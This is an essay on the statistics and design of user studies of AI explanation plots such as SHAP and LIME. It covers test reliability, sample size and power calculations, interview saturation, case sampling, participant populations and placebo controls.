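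When a misconception draws people to a wrong answer, few of those who don't know the right one choose it by luck, so the correction for guessing subtracts too much. If none of them did, the full 39% knew the answer. But confused people may choose the correct answer, "cannot infer", because it seems safe. If half of the people who don't know the answer do this, a group in which nobody knows it would score 50%, so a score of 39% would be no evidence that anyone understood. The share who knew the answer could therefore be higher or lower than the corrected figure of 9%.

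It is safer to report the uncorrected score next to the chance level, along with how many people chose each wrong answer. For scope questions, researchers should also report how often people chose "cannot infer" when the plot did contain the answer. Another option is to penalise wrong answers, as Jalali and colleagues did. They gave two points for a right answer and deducted one for a wrong answer. With three options, random guessing then scores zero on average. However, this favours people who are willing to guess when they half know the answer.

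When each person answers many questions, the spread of individual scores is more informative than the average. The best heatmap group averaged 69%, which corresponds to a *k* of 38%, but individual scores tended to be either high or near 50%. Someone guessing on all 20 charts has a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more right, so nearly all of the 23 people who scored that high must have learned something.

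### Making the scores dependable

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from luck. For a test of *n* right-or-wrong questions of similar difficulty, the Kuder–Richardson formula 21 estimates it from the average proportion correct, *p*, and the standard deviation of the proportions, *σ*:

$$r=\frac{n}{n-1}\left(1-\frac{p(1-p)}{n\sigma^2}\right)$$

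For the 20 heatmap questions, this gives a reliability of about 0.85 in the group with fully correct explanations and 0.21 in the group with the worst ones. The test was equally long in both groups, but almost everyone in the second was guessing, so there were few real differences between participants to measure. Researchers therefore need to check reliability in their own sample rather than copy the figure from an earlier study.

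The related Spearman–Brown formula estimates how reliability changes with test length. In the group with correct explanations, five questions would have a reliability of about 0.59 and one question about 0.22. Researchers could use the six waterfall questions to estimate how well a large group does on each skill, but not to tell which skills a particular person has. That would take several questions per skill and a separate score for each skill. Varying the wording also matters, because one badly worded question can make a skill look rare however many people answer it.

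A reliable test may still measure the wrong thing. Researchers can check this by giving the questions to some people without the plot. If they do as well as people who see it, the test measures general knowledge about houses. To test for trouble with charts in general, researchers can relabel the bars as a household budget, with an opening balance of 200, money in, money out and a closing balance of 220. Someone who can't find the largest item or the final balance in the budget has a problem with waterfall charts, whereas someone who fails only on the house plot is confused about the explanation. This is a better control than asking people how familiar they are with charts.

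Rating scales have a similar problem, since two scales with different names may measure the same thing. Collaris and colleagues had separate scales for how informative and how effective a plot was, but dropped one because the two had a correlation above 0.9.

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers should use an automated measure of explanation quality only after showing that it predicts how well people do a particular task. Comprehension scores should meet the same standard. If a scope question is useful, people who get it right should be less likely to recommend a pointless change to a loan applicant.

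Pilot tests can catch many faults before the main study. Asking a few people to think aloud would probably have revealed that the word "minimal" was easy to overlook in one of the questions used by Collaris and colleagues. Someone who knows the mathematics of SHAP should also take the test, since lay participants can't tell the researcher that the answer key is wrong.

Reusing questions saves work and makes studies easier to compare, but there are few good ones to reuse. Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems*, reviewed 65 user studies and found a lack of validation and standardisation. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale, for example, is widely used, but *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* notes that nobody has validated it psychometrically, which would include checking what its scores measure. That study used the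 scale without two of its seven statements, which assumed participants knew how to use the model or how accurate it was. Collaris and colleagues published all nine of their questions with the answer options. The ones about rank and sign are a good starting point for other studies of SHAP plots, but those about partial sums need new answer keys first.

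## How many participants a comprehension study needs

Even a well-written test gives unreliable results if too few people take it. How many a study needs depends on what the researchers want to claim. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, examined 220 explainable AI papers with user studies, published between January 2012 and July 2022, and found that 194 (88.2%) gave no reason for their sample size. Almost any reason would have counted, including a rule of thumb or a limited budget. None of the 27 purely qualitative papers gave a reason.

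Peters and Carman also found that 150 of the papers (68.2%) drew conclusions about people or users in general, and 127 of those had not justified their sample size. They read the wording strictly. "People prefer" counted as a general claim but "participants preferred" did not, and one general claim was enough to count a paper, even if it was more careful elsewhere. The 68.2% therefore measures how often researchers left out a qualification, not how often they were wrong.

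Among the quantitative papers, the correlation between sample size and how general the conclusions were was 0.17 and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.061). Peters and Carman took this as a sign that many of the conclusions lacked support. When they left out the papers that had not yet passed peer review, the correlation was 0.21 and significant (*p* = 0.027). The two results are nearly the same. The first analysis had a 95% confidence interval from about −0.01 to 0.34, so it could not rule out a moderate correlation. Similarly, studies that find no significant difference between two explanation plots often can't rule out a moderate difference.

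Small samples are also common in medicine, where participants are busy and expensive. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* covered 82 studies, which averaged 34.5 participants each. But about half of the purely quantitative studies (21) had 16 or fewer, and only six of those listed sample size as a limitation.

A modest sample can become very small once researchers divide it into groups. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) tested the explanation module of a machine-learning tool on 20 people, 10 experts and 10 novices. Half of each group saw three explanations one after another, and the other half saw them together. That left five people in each combination, so one person's result changes a group's percentage by 20 points. Five people are enough to show where an interface is awkward, but not whether experts and novices need different layouts.

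### What a handful of answers can establish

A confidence interval shows how much a small sample leaves open. For a percentage, a common choice is the Wilson interval. If a share $\hat p$ of *n* people answer correctly, its two ends are

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The simpler textbook formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, breaks down in small samples. For 11 people out of 12 it gives a range from 76% to 107%, and for five out of five it gives exactly 100% with no uncertainty at all.

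| Result | Observed share | 95% interval | 95% interval with ten times as many people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 11 data scientists questioned the spike at age 38 | 36% | 15% to 65% | 28% to 46% |
| 11 of 12 cardiologists said a report increased their trust | 92% | 65% to 99% | 85% to 95% |
| 5 of 5 members of a panel agree | 100% | 57% to 100% | 93% to 100% |

The first row does not show whether most data scientists would miss the spike or notice it. The second row shows that a majority of similar cardiologists would probably say the same, but the true share could be two thirds or nearly everyone. Even a unanimous panel of five is not conclusive. If only 57% of all clinicians agreed with a statement, about one in 17 panels of five would still agree with it unanimously.

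These intervals also assume that the participants are a random sample of the people the researchers want to describe. Volunteers from one company or hospital rarely are, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Small samples can still reveal large differences. In the similar study at the Dutch bank ING, 9 of 10 data scientists noticed a spike, which gives an interval from 60% to 98%. This overlaps slightly with the 15% to 65% from the census study, but comparing 9 of 10 with 4 of 11 directly gives a *p*-value of about 0.02, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The two studies also differed in their features, participants and scoring, so the test can't show what caused the gap.

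For a difference between two average scores, the interval is

$$(\bar x_1-\bar x_2)\pm t\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{n_1}+\frac{s_2^2}{n_2}}$$

where the *s* terms are the standard deviations and *t* is about 2.08 for groups of 11 and 12. In the *Titanic* study by Naqvi and colleagues, novices scored 6.7 percentage points higher than experts. The standard deviations were 16.4 points for the novices and 17.3 for the experts, so the interval runs from about −8 to +21. On a ten-question test, the novices' true advantage could be two questions, or the experts could be nearly one question ahead. The data are compatible with several stories about expertise, including the ordinary one in which experts read the plots slightly better.

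The QCancer study shows the same problem in a larger sample. Rago and colleagues found no evidence that their 69 medical students recognised the definition of occlusion more often than that of SHAP. The interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.76 to 2.13. If 24% of students recognise the SHAP definition, the interval includes rates from 19% to 40% for occlusion. "No evidence of a difference" describes this result accurately, but a reader could easily remember it as "no difference".

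### Planning to detect a difference

Researchers can work out before a study how likely it is to miss something. Suppose that 60% of people read one plot correctly and 75% read another correctly, and that each participant answers one question about one of the plots. The number of people required in each group is approximately

$$n=\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

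The usual significance level of 5% gives a $z_\alpha$ of 1.96, and statistical power of 80% (an 80% chance of detecting the difference) gives a $z_\beta$ of 0.84. The required sample is then 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.1875) / 0.0225, or about 150 people per group.

| People per group | Power | Smallest difference that would be significant |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 14% | 33 points |
| 30 | 24% | 23 points |
| 50 | 37% | 18 points |
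| 100 | 63% | 13 points |
| 150 | 80% | 10 points |
| 200 | 90% | 9 points |

A study with 15 people per group would miss the difference about six times out of seven. When it did find the difference, it would exaggerate its size. If 9 of 15 people read the first plot correctly, at least 14 of 15 would have to read the second one correctly for the result to be significant. That is a gap of at least 33 points, more than twice the true difference of 15 points. By the same approximation, the significant results would overstate the difference almost threefold on average.

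The exaggeration does more harm if journals prefer significant results. Someone planning the next study may read that the second plot raises scores from 60% to 93% and put those figures into the formula, which gives 22 people per group. A study of that size has only 19% power to detect the real difference of 15 points, so it will probably find no significant difference, and people may conclude that the original result was due to chance even though the second plot is better.

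For this reason, *How big a sample do I need?*, a textbook chapter on statistical power, warns against taking the expected effect from earlier studies and recommends starting from the smallest effect of interest. For explanation plots, the size of that effect depends on who will use them. A bank that sends a plot to 100,000 refused applicants might care about a gain of five percentage points, since 5,000 more people would read the plot correctly. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% takes nearly 1,500 people per group. A hospital choosing a plot for 30 doctors could reasonably ignore a difference that small, and would learn more by testing the doctors themselves.

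Comparing how much different groups of people benefit takes even more participants. If the second plot helps experts by 15 points more than it helps novices, a study needs about 300 people in each of the four combinations of plot and expertise, or 1,200 in total, to detect this. That is four times as many as it needs to detect a 15-point difference between the two plots overall. Studies that find no effect of expertise on which plot works best have usually been much smaller.

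### How three studies chose their numbers

Collaris and colleagues planned their first house-price experiment with a power calculation. They wanted a 90% chance of detecting a medium difference (half a standard deviation) between any two of their three plots, with a stricter significance level because there were three comparisons. This required about 288 people, and they estimated that each additional design would require about 100 more. They therefore tested only the standard designs and left the redesigned plots to a second experiment. Of the 284 people who responded, 267 remained after attention checks, slightly below the target.

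The sample was large enough to make one null result informative. On basic questions, the regression coefficient for the waterfall plot compared with the bar chart was 0.09, with a standard error of 0.23. If people answer 87% of these questions correctly with a bar chart, the 95% interval for the waterfall plot is roughly 83% to 92%, so a large advantage for either plot is unlikely.

The result is less conclusive for the three additivity questions, where the waterfall plot was supposed to help. Its estimated lead was seven points, but the researchers had planned the experiment to detect a medium effect, which would be about 17 points on these questions, judging by how much scores varied between people. Their recommendation of the simpler bar chart is still reasonable, but it is based partly on a preference for simplicity, and they did not prove that the two plots are equal.

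For the Explanation Navigator experiment, Xuan and colleagues also assumed a medium effect but accepted 80% power. They calculated that they needed 53 people in each of six subgroups, or 318 in total. They recruited 320 and kept 316. The Navigator's advantage over the explanation alone was 37 to 44 percentage points, which a much smaller study would have detected. The extra people were more useful for comparing the two chatbots, which differed by only 16 points for SHAP bars.

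The earlier study of explicated and unspecified information used a rule of thumb instead. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023), a retitled version of the paper on that study, assumes that high power requires 20 people per variable. The study had eight variables, which gives 160 people, and the researchers recruited 200 to be cautious.

Such a rule can't guarantee high power, because it ignores the size of the effect. According to the power table in *How big a sample do I need?*, a comparison with 20 people per group has 87% power if the groups differ by a full standard deviation, 34% if they differ by half and about 10% if they differ by a fifth. The 200 participants were still enough for some of the study's main results. For example, 39% recognised that a counterfactual left a question open, with an interval of roughly 33% to 46%. The sample was less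 suitable for comparing the two models, since only about 100 people saw explanations of each.

A power calculation is the easiest of the three approaches to check, because readers can see the assumed effect and dispute it. But a calculation that assumes a "medium" effect is partly a rule of thumb too. It shows what size of effect the study could detect, but not whether a smaller effect would have mattered.

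A very large sample can make a trivial difference statistically significant, as Peters and Carman point out. With 546 people, Collaris and colleagues could detect the slight drop in scores among people who reported more AI knowledge, but such a small drop would be a poor reason to give experts and novices different charts.

### Learning more from each person

A study can increase its power by recruiting more people, but *How big a sample do I need?* also recommends reducing the noise in the measurements. For a comprehension test, that often means asking more questions.

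Suppose again that the true success rates with two plots are 60% and 75%, and that individual success rates vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 15 points. With one question per person, the study needs about 150 people per group. With ten questions per person, it needs about 29. Further questions help less and less, because they measure the same people more precisely without showing how other people would do. Even with unlimited questions, the study would need about 16 people per group.

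The analysis has to account for who gave each answer. In this example, 300 answers from 30 people provide only about as much information as one answer each from 160 people.

Another option is to show every participant every plot. *Fiper* (Cappuccio, 2024) used this design because only 15 data science students took part. Each student worked with three kinds of explanation and gave an opinion on them. This design compares each person's responses with their own, so differences in how well students read charts matter little. If people's scores on two plots have a correlation of 0.5, such a study needs about a quarter as many people in total as one with separate groups.

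But people learn as they go, as they did with the force plot in the first house-price experiment. Collaris and colleagues could see this because they varied the order and had enough people to compare the first plots people saw separately. Three explanations can be shown in six orders, so with 15 people, only two or three see each order. Researchers can still balance the orders so that practice doesn't favour one explanation, but they can't learn much about how practice changed the results.

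### What a few people can reveal

Interviews and think-aloud sessions can uncover misreadings that the researchers had not thought of and would not have put in a test. One participant may be enough to reveal such a misreading. In the expert study for *FINCH* (2025), a tool that shows how features interact in a prediction, one participant thought that the displayed "uncertainty" was the model's uncertainty about its prediction. Developers have a reason to reword such a label whether 5% or 50% of users would make the same mistake.

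The discussions in the *FINCH* study also showed that some participants thought one of the rating questions was about validating the model, when the researchers had meant to ask about features that help people decide how far to trust it. A hundred more ratings would have made the average more precise, but it would still have combined answers to two different questions.

The chance of finding a problem depends on how common it is. If a misreading affects a share *p* of users, the probability that at least one of *n* participants shows it is

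$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Share of users affected | 3 people | 5 people | 11 people | 20 people | People needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 67% | 84% | 98% | over 99% | 9 |
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 69% | 88% | 29 |
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 43% | 64% | 59 |

The common advice to test software with five users is reasonable for finding problems that affect many users, but not for finding rarer ones. Five people have an 84% chance of revealing a problem that affects 31% of users, but they will more often miss than find one that affects 10%. A rare misreading can still be serious, for example if a doctor reads a bar backwards and treats a patient on that basis.

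The formula also assumes that anyone who misreads the plot will reveal it. Someone who thinks a SHAP value is a probability may talk about the longest bar without ever saying so. The real chance of finding a misreading is therefore usually lower than in the table, and researchers have to ask participants what a bar means.

A small pilot study can improve a larger one. Before recruiting their 200 participants, Xuan, Small and colleagues tried the explanations and questions on 12 researchers, then tested the procedure on 15 people from Prolific. They had planned to compare a high-stakes scenario, diagnosing a chronic disease, with a low-stakes one, a general health check. Most of the researchers in the pilot thought both were high-stakes, so the team dropped the second scenario. If they had kept it, the main study might have shown no difference between the scenarios simply because their stakes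 did not differ as intended.

Small studies can also follow people for longer. For *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users*, McAreavey, Liu and colleagues (2024) installed smart radiator valves in ten homes in early 2023 and followed 18 people for seven weeks. The system learned how warm each household liked a room at different energy prices and displayed its simple model in interactive charts. The researchers simulated attacks on the system, for example by feeding it false training data, to see whether people would use the charts to find the problem. Some did, but participants generally made little use of the explanations.

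A 15-minute online quiz could not have shown this, because the quiz tells people to look at the plot. Eighteen participants is a large sample for a study with visits, diaries and repeated interviews. Using Peters and Carman's data, McAreavey and colleagues found that eight earlier qualitative studies involving lay users had a median of 11 participants. But the 18 people shared ten heating systems, and members of a household presumably talked to one another about the temperature, so the study has fewer than 18 independent answers to a question such as what share of people ever open the charts.

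### When to stop interviewing

Qualitative researchers often justify their sample size by saturation, the point at which further interviews bring no new ideas. Naqvi and colleagues stopped recruiting at 23 people because they all agreed that they had reached saturation.

This is plausible for common ideas. An idea that one data scientist in ten would express has a 91% chance of coming up at least once in 23 interviews. In the 11 interviews with novices, the chance is 69%, so the study could more easily have missed something that only novices think. Saturation is also hard to recognise as it happens. Even if the last five interviews contain nothing new, an idea that one person in ten would express could still be missing, because there is a 59% chance that none of those five people would mention it.

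Saturation also depends on how finely the researchers categorize what people say. A broad category such as "confused by the axis" may yield nothing new after six interviews, but it may take many more to separate participants who thought the axis showed a probability from those who thought it showed a slope. A claim of saturation is more convincing if the paper shows how many new ideas came from each successive interview.

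Even complete saturation would not make the test scores in Naqvi and colleagues' study more precise. Their 23 interviews can be used to describe how some experts and novices work with SHAP, but not to rank the two groups by accuracy.

In *XALIGN* (October 2026), Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues tested their tool on an even smaller group of three specialists, two in visualisation and one in meteorological data. The tool, also called XALIGN, displays SHAP and LIME results for the same model side by side and marks how often the model's decision rules use each range of a feature, so that people can see where explanations disagree. Each specialist had a single think-aloud session, first taking a tour of the tool and then working with a model that classified weather data.

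All three specialists agreed that they could identify the features driving a prediction. When asked whether they understood *why* the model had made it, one agreed and two were unsure. All three said the tool showed which features were important but made the reason for a prediction harder to work out. The researchers connect this with interactions between features. These comments are useful even from three people because they explain the ratings and identify something the tool lacks. The ratings alone would mean very little, since one out of three is compatible with anywhere from 6% to 79% of similar specialists saying they understood why.

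The participants also asked for a way to compare the three weather classes side by side, so the researchers added a tab for this. Three people are enough to justify an easy change to a prototype, but not to show that the change worked. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues state that they have not evaluated the new tab.

They are similarly careful about most of their other results. They describe the study as initial feedback and list the small sample and the lack of a comparison with another tool as limitations. Their weakest inference is about who should use XALIGN. The meteorological expert had more trouble than the other two participants connecting the rules with the SHAP and LIME results, and the researchers suggest that the tool suits people who already know something about explanation methods. That may well be true, but the evidence comes from one person, who differed from the other two in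 profession as well as in knowledge of explainable AI.

Three participants are also too few to show that a misreading is rare. If a misreading affects 63% of users, there is a one in 20 chance that none of the three will make it.

### Matching the sample to the claim

A sample large enough to support one claim can be far too small for another. The last three rows of the table assume one right-or-wrong question per person, success rates between about 60% and 75%, and 80% statistical power.

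| Claim | Design | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Some people misread the plot in this way | Interviews or think-aloud sessions | One clear case is enough, but finding it may take 29 if it affects 10% of users |
| This share of users misread the plot | A test given to a sample of those users | 100 for a margin of 10 points either way, 400 for a margin of 5 |
| One plot is easier to read than another | Random assignment to the plots | 150 per plot for a difference of 15 points |
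| Two plots are about equally easy to read | Random assignment, with the largest acceptable difference set in advance | 410 per plot to rule out a difference of 10 points |
| One plot's advantage is larger for experts than for novices | Random assignment within each group | 300 in each of the four combinations, for a difference of 15 points in the advantage |

Showing that two plots are about equally easy to understand takes more people than showing that one is better, because the study has to rule out a meaningful difference in either direction. Yet papers often conclude that two plots are equally easy because a small study found no difference. A researcher who can recruit only 30 people would do better to report the confidence interval for the difference and say which differences the study can't rule out.

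The three stages of the research by Kaur and colleagues support different claims. They acknowledged that their six initial interviews could not produce a complete list of common problems. A problem that one data scientist in ten would mention had only a 47% chance of coming up. Watching 11 people showed that some data scientists accept a suspicious spike and how they explain it to themselves, but not how many would accept it. The survey of 197 people was large enough to estimate how common a misunderstanding was. In the survey, 48% of descriptions showed no understanding of the score axis on a global plot. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 41% to 55%, so the misunderstanding was widespread among people like the respondents.

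## Which people, cases and comparisons a study samples

A comprehension study samples cases as well as people, and it can include many people but very few cases. In the first house-price experiment by Collaris and colleagues, 267 people read plots of two houses. If one of those plots had two bars of nearly equal length, every participant faced the same difficulty. Adding participants would only have made the estimate of that plot's difficulty more precise.

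### Why more people cannot replace more cases

Suppose that people read waterfall plots better than bar charts by 10 percentage points on average, but that this advantage varies from house to house with a standard deviation of 10 points. A researcher assigns *N* people to each type of plot and asks everyone one question about each of *m* houses. The standard error of the estimated advantage is roughly

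$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{m}+\frac{2\sigma^2}{N}+\frac{2s^2}{Nm}}$$

where *τ* is the variation between houses (10 points), *σ* is the variation in ability between people (say 15 points), and *s* is the luck in a single right-or-wrong answer (about 44 points). More people reduce the second and third terms but not the first.

| People per plot | 2 houses | 10 houses | 20 houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.8 points | 5.2 points | 4.2 points |
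| 500 | 7.4 points | 3.4 points | 2.5 points |
| 5,000 | 7.1 points | 3.2 points | 2.3 points |

A study in which 50 people per plot judge ten houses gives a more precise estimate than one in which 5,000 judge two. With 500 people and two houses, the 95% interval extends about 14 points either side of the estimate. An analysis that ignored the differences between houses would give an interval of about 4 points either side, which is right for those two houses but far too narrow for houses in general.

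The 10-point variation is invented for the example. If a plot helped equally with every house, two houses would be enough, but a study of two houses can't show that it does. The advantage seemed to vary in the study by Jalali and colleagues, where SHAP users did better than LIME users on the first apartment but not on the second.

### Repeated answers and mixed models

Several answers from one person are worth less than the same number of answers from different people, because someone who misunderstands the chart tends to get many questions wrong. If *n* people each give *k* answers, and two answers from the same person have a correlation of *ρ*, the equivalent number of independent answers is

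$$\frac{nk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

This formula applies when each person sees only one version of the explanation. In the first salary experiment by Tešić and Hahn, 93 people gave nine ratings each. If the correlation between ratings from the same person was 0.3, the 837 ratings carried about as much information as 246 independent ones.

Answers about the same case are related too, since a confusing case confuses many people. A mixed model handles both problems at once. It estimates the effect that the researchers care about together with random effects, which are adjustments for the particular people and cases that happened to be in the study. For person *i*'s answer about case *j*, the model could be

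$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\beta_0+\beta_1x_{ij}+u_i+w_j+v_jx_{ij}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability of a correct answer, and $x_{ij}$ is 1 for a waterfall plot and 0 for a bar chart. The average advantage of the waterfall plot is $\beta_1$. The random effects are $u_i$ for the person's ability, $w_j$ for how easy the case is, and $v_j$ for how much more or less than average the waterfall plot helps with that case. The model treats each kind of random effect as a set of draws from a bell curve and estimates how wide the curve is. If the curve for $v_j$ is wide, the confidence interval for $\beta_1$ becomes wider as well. Without that last term, the model assumes that the waterfall plot helps equally with every case, and the interval will be too narrow if it doesn't.

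A mixed model can't make up for having only two cases, because two cases give very little information about how much results vary from case to case. A better design is to prepare perhaps 40 cases and show each participant ten at random. Software can draw the extra plots in seconds, and the researcher can calculate the correct answers to questions about rank, sign and total from the SHAP values.

The choice of cases also affects the scores. Suppose readers find the top feature 90% of the time when one bar is clearly the longest, and 50% of the time when the two longest bars are close in length. If one plot in ten is of the second kind, a random selection of cases gives an average of 86%, while a selection with equal numbers of both kinds gives 70%. Oversampling difficult cases is sensible because people need the most help with them, but the researcher then has to report the two kinds separately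 or weight them by how often they occur.

A study that shows participants 40 houses may still cover only one model. Collaris and colleagues and Jalali and colleagues both used the Boston housing data, so their studies can't show how people read plots about medical risks. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) acknowledges this limit. Its method for designing explanations did better than existing approaches in a single application, spotting fake reviews, and the paper leaves open whether the result would hold in other fields or languages.

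### Who stands in for whom

Crowd workers are a reasonable sample for testing whether a bank's ordinary customers can read a plot, but a poor one if the readers will be doctors. According to *Towards Better User Requirements* (2022), many studies relied on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who did not represent any particular profession or context of use. The problem has continued, and *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists too little testing with the intended users among the field's main weaknesses, along with studies that have no realistic context.

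Professionals are difficult to recruit, so some studies include only a few. Among the studies from 2023 listed in *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (2025), one had nine air traffic controllers evaluate LIME, SHAP and a third tool. Another tested explanations on 161 non-experts but only three machine-learning experts.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found that many papers tested college students even though the systems were for pilots, doctors or cybersecurity specialists. It isn't obvious which way this biases the results. Students may be more used to taking tests and reading unfamiliar charts than a nurse is, and so read the bars better. But they know less about the subject, so they may miss an implausible bar that the nurse would question.

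Many of the papers also didn't say whether participants knew the researchers, and 13 of the 128 papers that tested people didn't say how many took part. Colleagues of the researchers have a motive to be kind about an explanation, and they may already know how it works. Questions with correct answers, such as which bar in a plot is third-longest, reduce the effect of kindness because goodwill doesn't help anyone answer them. But colleagues who know the method will probably still score higher than its eventual users.

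### Participants who use AI

Naqvi and colleagues had to discard their first round of recruitment for the *Titanic* study. They had advertised on Reddit and LinkedIn and received 400 responses with high scores on a validated test of AI knowledge. They found in interviews that most people knew much less than their scores suggested and were using generative AI during the study. A self-assessment questionnaire didn't help either, because almost everyone rated their own AI knowledge highly.

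The researchers restarted recruitment through university newsletters, company Slack channels, specialist LinkedIn groups and personal contacts, and asked participants to keep their cameras on. Of the 290 people who responded, 108 qualified and 23 completed the study. The new participants were easier to trust but less varied. All were between 21 and 30, and 21 of the 23 had a graduate degree.

Naqvi and colleagues noticed the problem because they talked to people for over an hour. A researcher running an anonymous online quiz sees only the answers, and a participant can easily give a chatbot a screenshot of the plot. Suppose that 60% of people read one plot correctly and 75% read another, but a fifth of participants use a chatbot that is right 95% of the time with either. The scores become 67% and 79%. Both plots look easier than they are, and the gap shrinks from 15 points to 12. A larger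 sample would make these figures more precise but would not correct them.

This one study doesn't show how common AI use is among online participants, or that earlier online results are wrong. Researchers could check those results by giving the same questions to a smaller group supervised by video call. If that group scored much lower, AI use among the unsupervised participants would be one possible reason, although people who agree to a video call may also differ in other ways.

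### Where participants live

A chart that readers in one country understand may confuse readers in another. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) reviewed 206 user studies published between 2012 and July 2022. Of these, 99 didn't report participants' country, region or other cultural background. The other 107 did, and 87 of them (81%) tested only people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, which have about 12% of the world's population. Eleven had mixed samples, and nine had only people from elsewhere. Half of the 107 included participants from the United States.

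Only 13 of the 206 papers mentioned that culture might limit how far their results applied. Of the 107 papers with cultural information, 75 drew at least one conclusion about people or users in general, and 63 of those 75 had only Western participants.

Peters and Carman argue that participants' culture matters because people in different cultures explain behaviour differently. In earlier psychological studies, participants in the United States tended to explain behaviour by a person's character or beliefs, while participants in India, Korea, Saudi Arabia and China referred more to social roles and circumstances. Feature importance describes what happened inside the model, so it may suit people like the US participants better.

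The argument is weakest where it moves from explaining people to explaining models. Those studies were about explaining human behaviour, and someone who explains a bank robbery by economic hardship may still be satisfied with a list of features for a loan model. Peters and Carman acknowledge that none of the 206 studies tested this. Their argument is also mainly about which explanations people prefer, and it gives less reason to expect people to differ in how they read a bar's length.

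Chart conventions could affect how people read plots more directly. Some participants in the loan study by Kaufman and colleagues disliked SHAP's use of red for positive contributions, but Chinese stock charts normally show rises in red. Readers of Arabic or Hebrew might also follow a waterfall plot differently from readers of English. These are guesses, but researchers could test them by asking people in two countries the same questions.

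Peters and Carman recommend recruiting through Prolific or LabintheWild rather than Mechanical Turk, where about 80% of workers were American. LabintheWild is a website designed to reach participants from more countries. Prolific doesn't guarantee a varied sample, however. Xuan, Small and colleagues used it for their study of explicated and unspecified information and recruited only people in the UK.

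### What to compare a plot with

A score of 70% on a comprehension test means little without a comparison. If some participants answer without any explanation, their score shows how far people get with general knowledge and guessing. Comparing a complicated plot with a simpler chart, such as the bar chart in the house-price experiments, shows whether the plot's extra elements are worth having. The simpler chart has to be a good one, but Suh and colleagues found papers that asked participants to compare a new explanation with a clearly worse one, such as one with grammatical or logical errors.

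The third option is a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but contains no useful information about the prediction. Comparing a real explanation with a placebo shows whether people benefit from the content or just from having something to look at. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue that beating no explanation is inadequate evidence of an explanation's quality, because they expect almost any explanation to look better than none. The study of fake hotel reviews supports this, since random highlighting helped people almost as much as LIME did.

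*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) distinguishes studies that compare a sham system with a baseline from studies that compare a sham system with a working one. The first comparison measures the effect of expectations, and the second measures what the working system adds. An experiment with three groups can make both comparisons.

Studies in this field have used placebo controls for some time. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) used one in a large experiment and found that feature attributions improved people's decisions only marginally and sometimes made them worse.

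*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used three conditions to test whether a written explanation from a language model adds anything to SHAP. Participants judged how large a model's error was. Everyone saw the features, the SHAP explanation and measures of the model's performance. Some saw nothing else, some also got a text about the case, and others got a text about a different case.

| Text shown with SHAP | Correct answers | Average confidence |
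|---|---|---|
| None | 54 of 120 (45.0%) | 3.81 |
| About this case | 115 of 240 (47.9%) | 3.95 |
| About a different case (placebo) | 110 of 240 (45.8%) | 3.90 |

The paper concludes that the three conditions are indistinguishable on accuracy and that both kinds of text raise confidence. The accuracy estimate is imprecise, however. Compared with no text, the plausible odds ratios for the real text run from 0.68 to 2.28, which from a baseline of 45% correct means anywhere from 36% to 65%. The increase in confidence was significant for the real text (*p* = 0.002) and borderline for the placebo (*p* = 0.051). The experiment also can't show whether the SHAP explanation helped, because every group saw it.

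A placebo text about a different case still contains some information. It may help people by describing how the model generally behaves, or mislead them by naming the wrong features. The same is true of a SHAP plot with shuffled bars. If people do better with the real plot than with a shuffled one, the real plot may have helped them or the shuffled one may have harmed them, and the study needs a group with no plot to tell which. A true but useless statement, such as "The model used the size, age and location of this house," would be a more neutral placebo.

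*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025) reviewed studies on saliency maps, which are heatmaps that mark the parts of an image a model relied on. It found that the maps' effects depended heavily on what researchers compared them with.

### How often studies meet these standards

*Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analyses 607 explainable AI papers with user studies. It reports that most of the studies lacked reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, a comparison with a baseline, or placebo explanations. It also reports that the users and applications in most studies bore little resemblance to real ones.

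Studies in medicine have similar gaps. In *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts* (2025), Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues surveyed 42 papers from 2018 to 2023 in which medical practitioners evaluated explanations. In a typical study, up to ten specialists looked at up to ten cases each.

| What the researchers did | Papers (of 42) |
|---|---|
| Assessed an explanation without comparing it with anything | 16 |
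| Asked for opinions and other judgements instead of decisions about patients | 24 |
| Did no statistical test | 29 |
| Did not discuss how they rewarded participants | 38 |
| Registered their plans in advance | 0 |

Another 14 papers compared practitioners working alone with practitioners who had an AI system and its explanations, so their results can't separate the benefit of the explanation from that of the prediction. Only two or three papers compared explained predictions with unexplained ones. Participants in one study received co-authorship as a reward, which gave them an interest in a good result.

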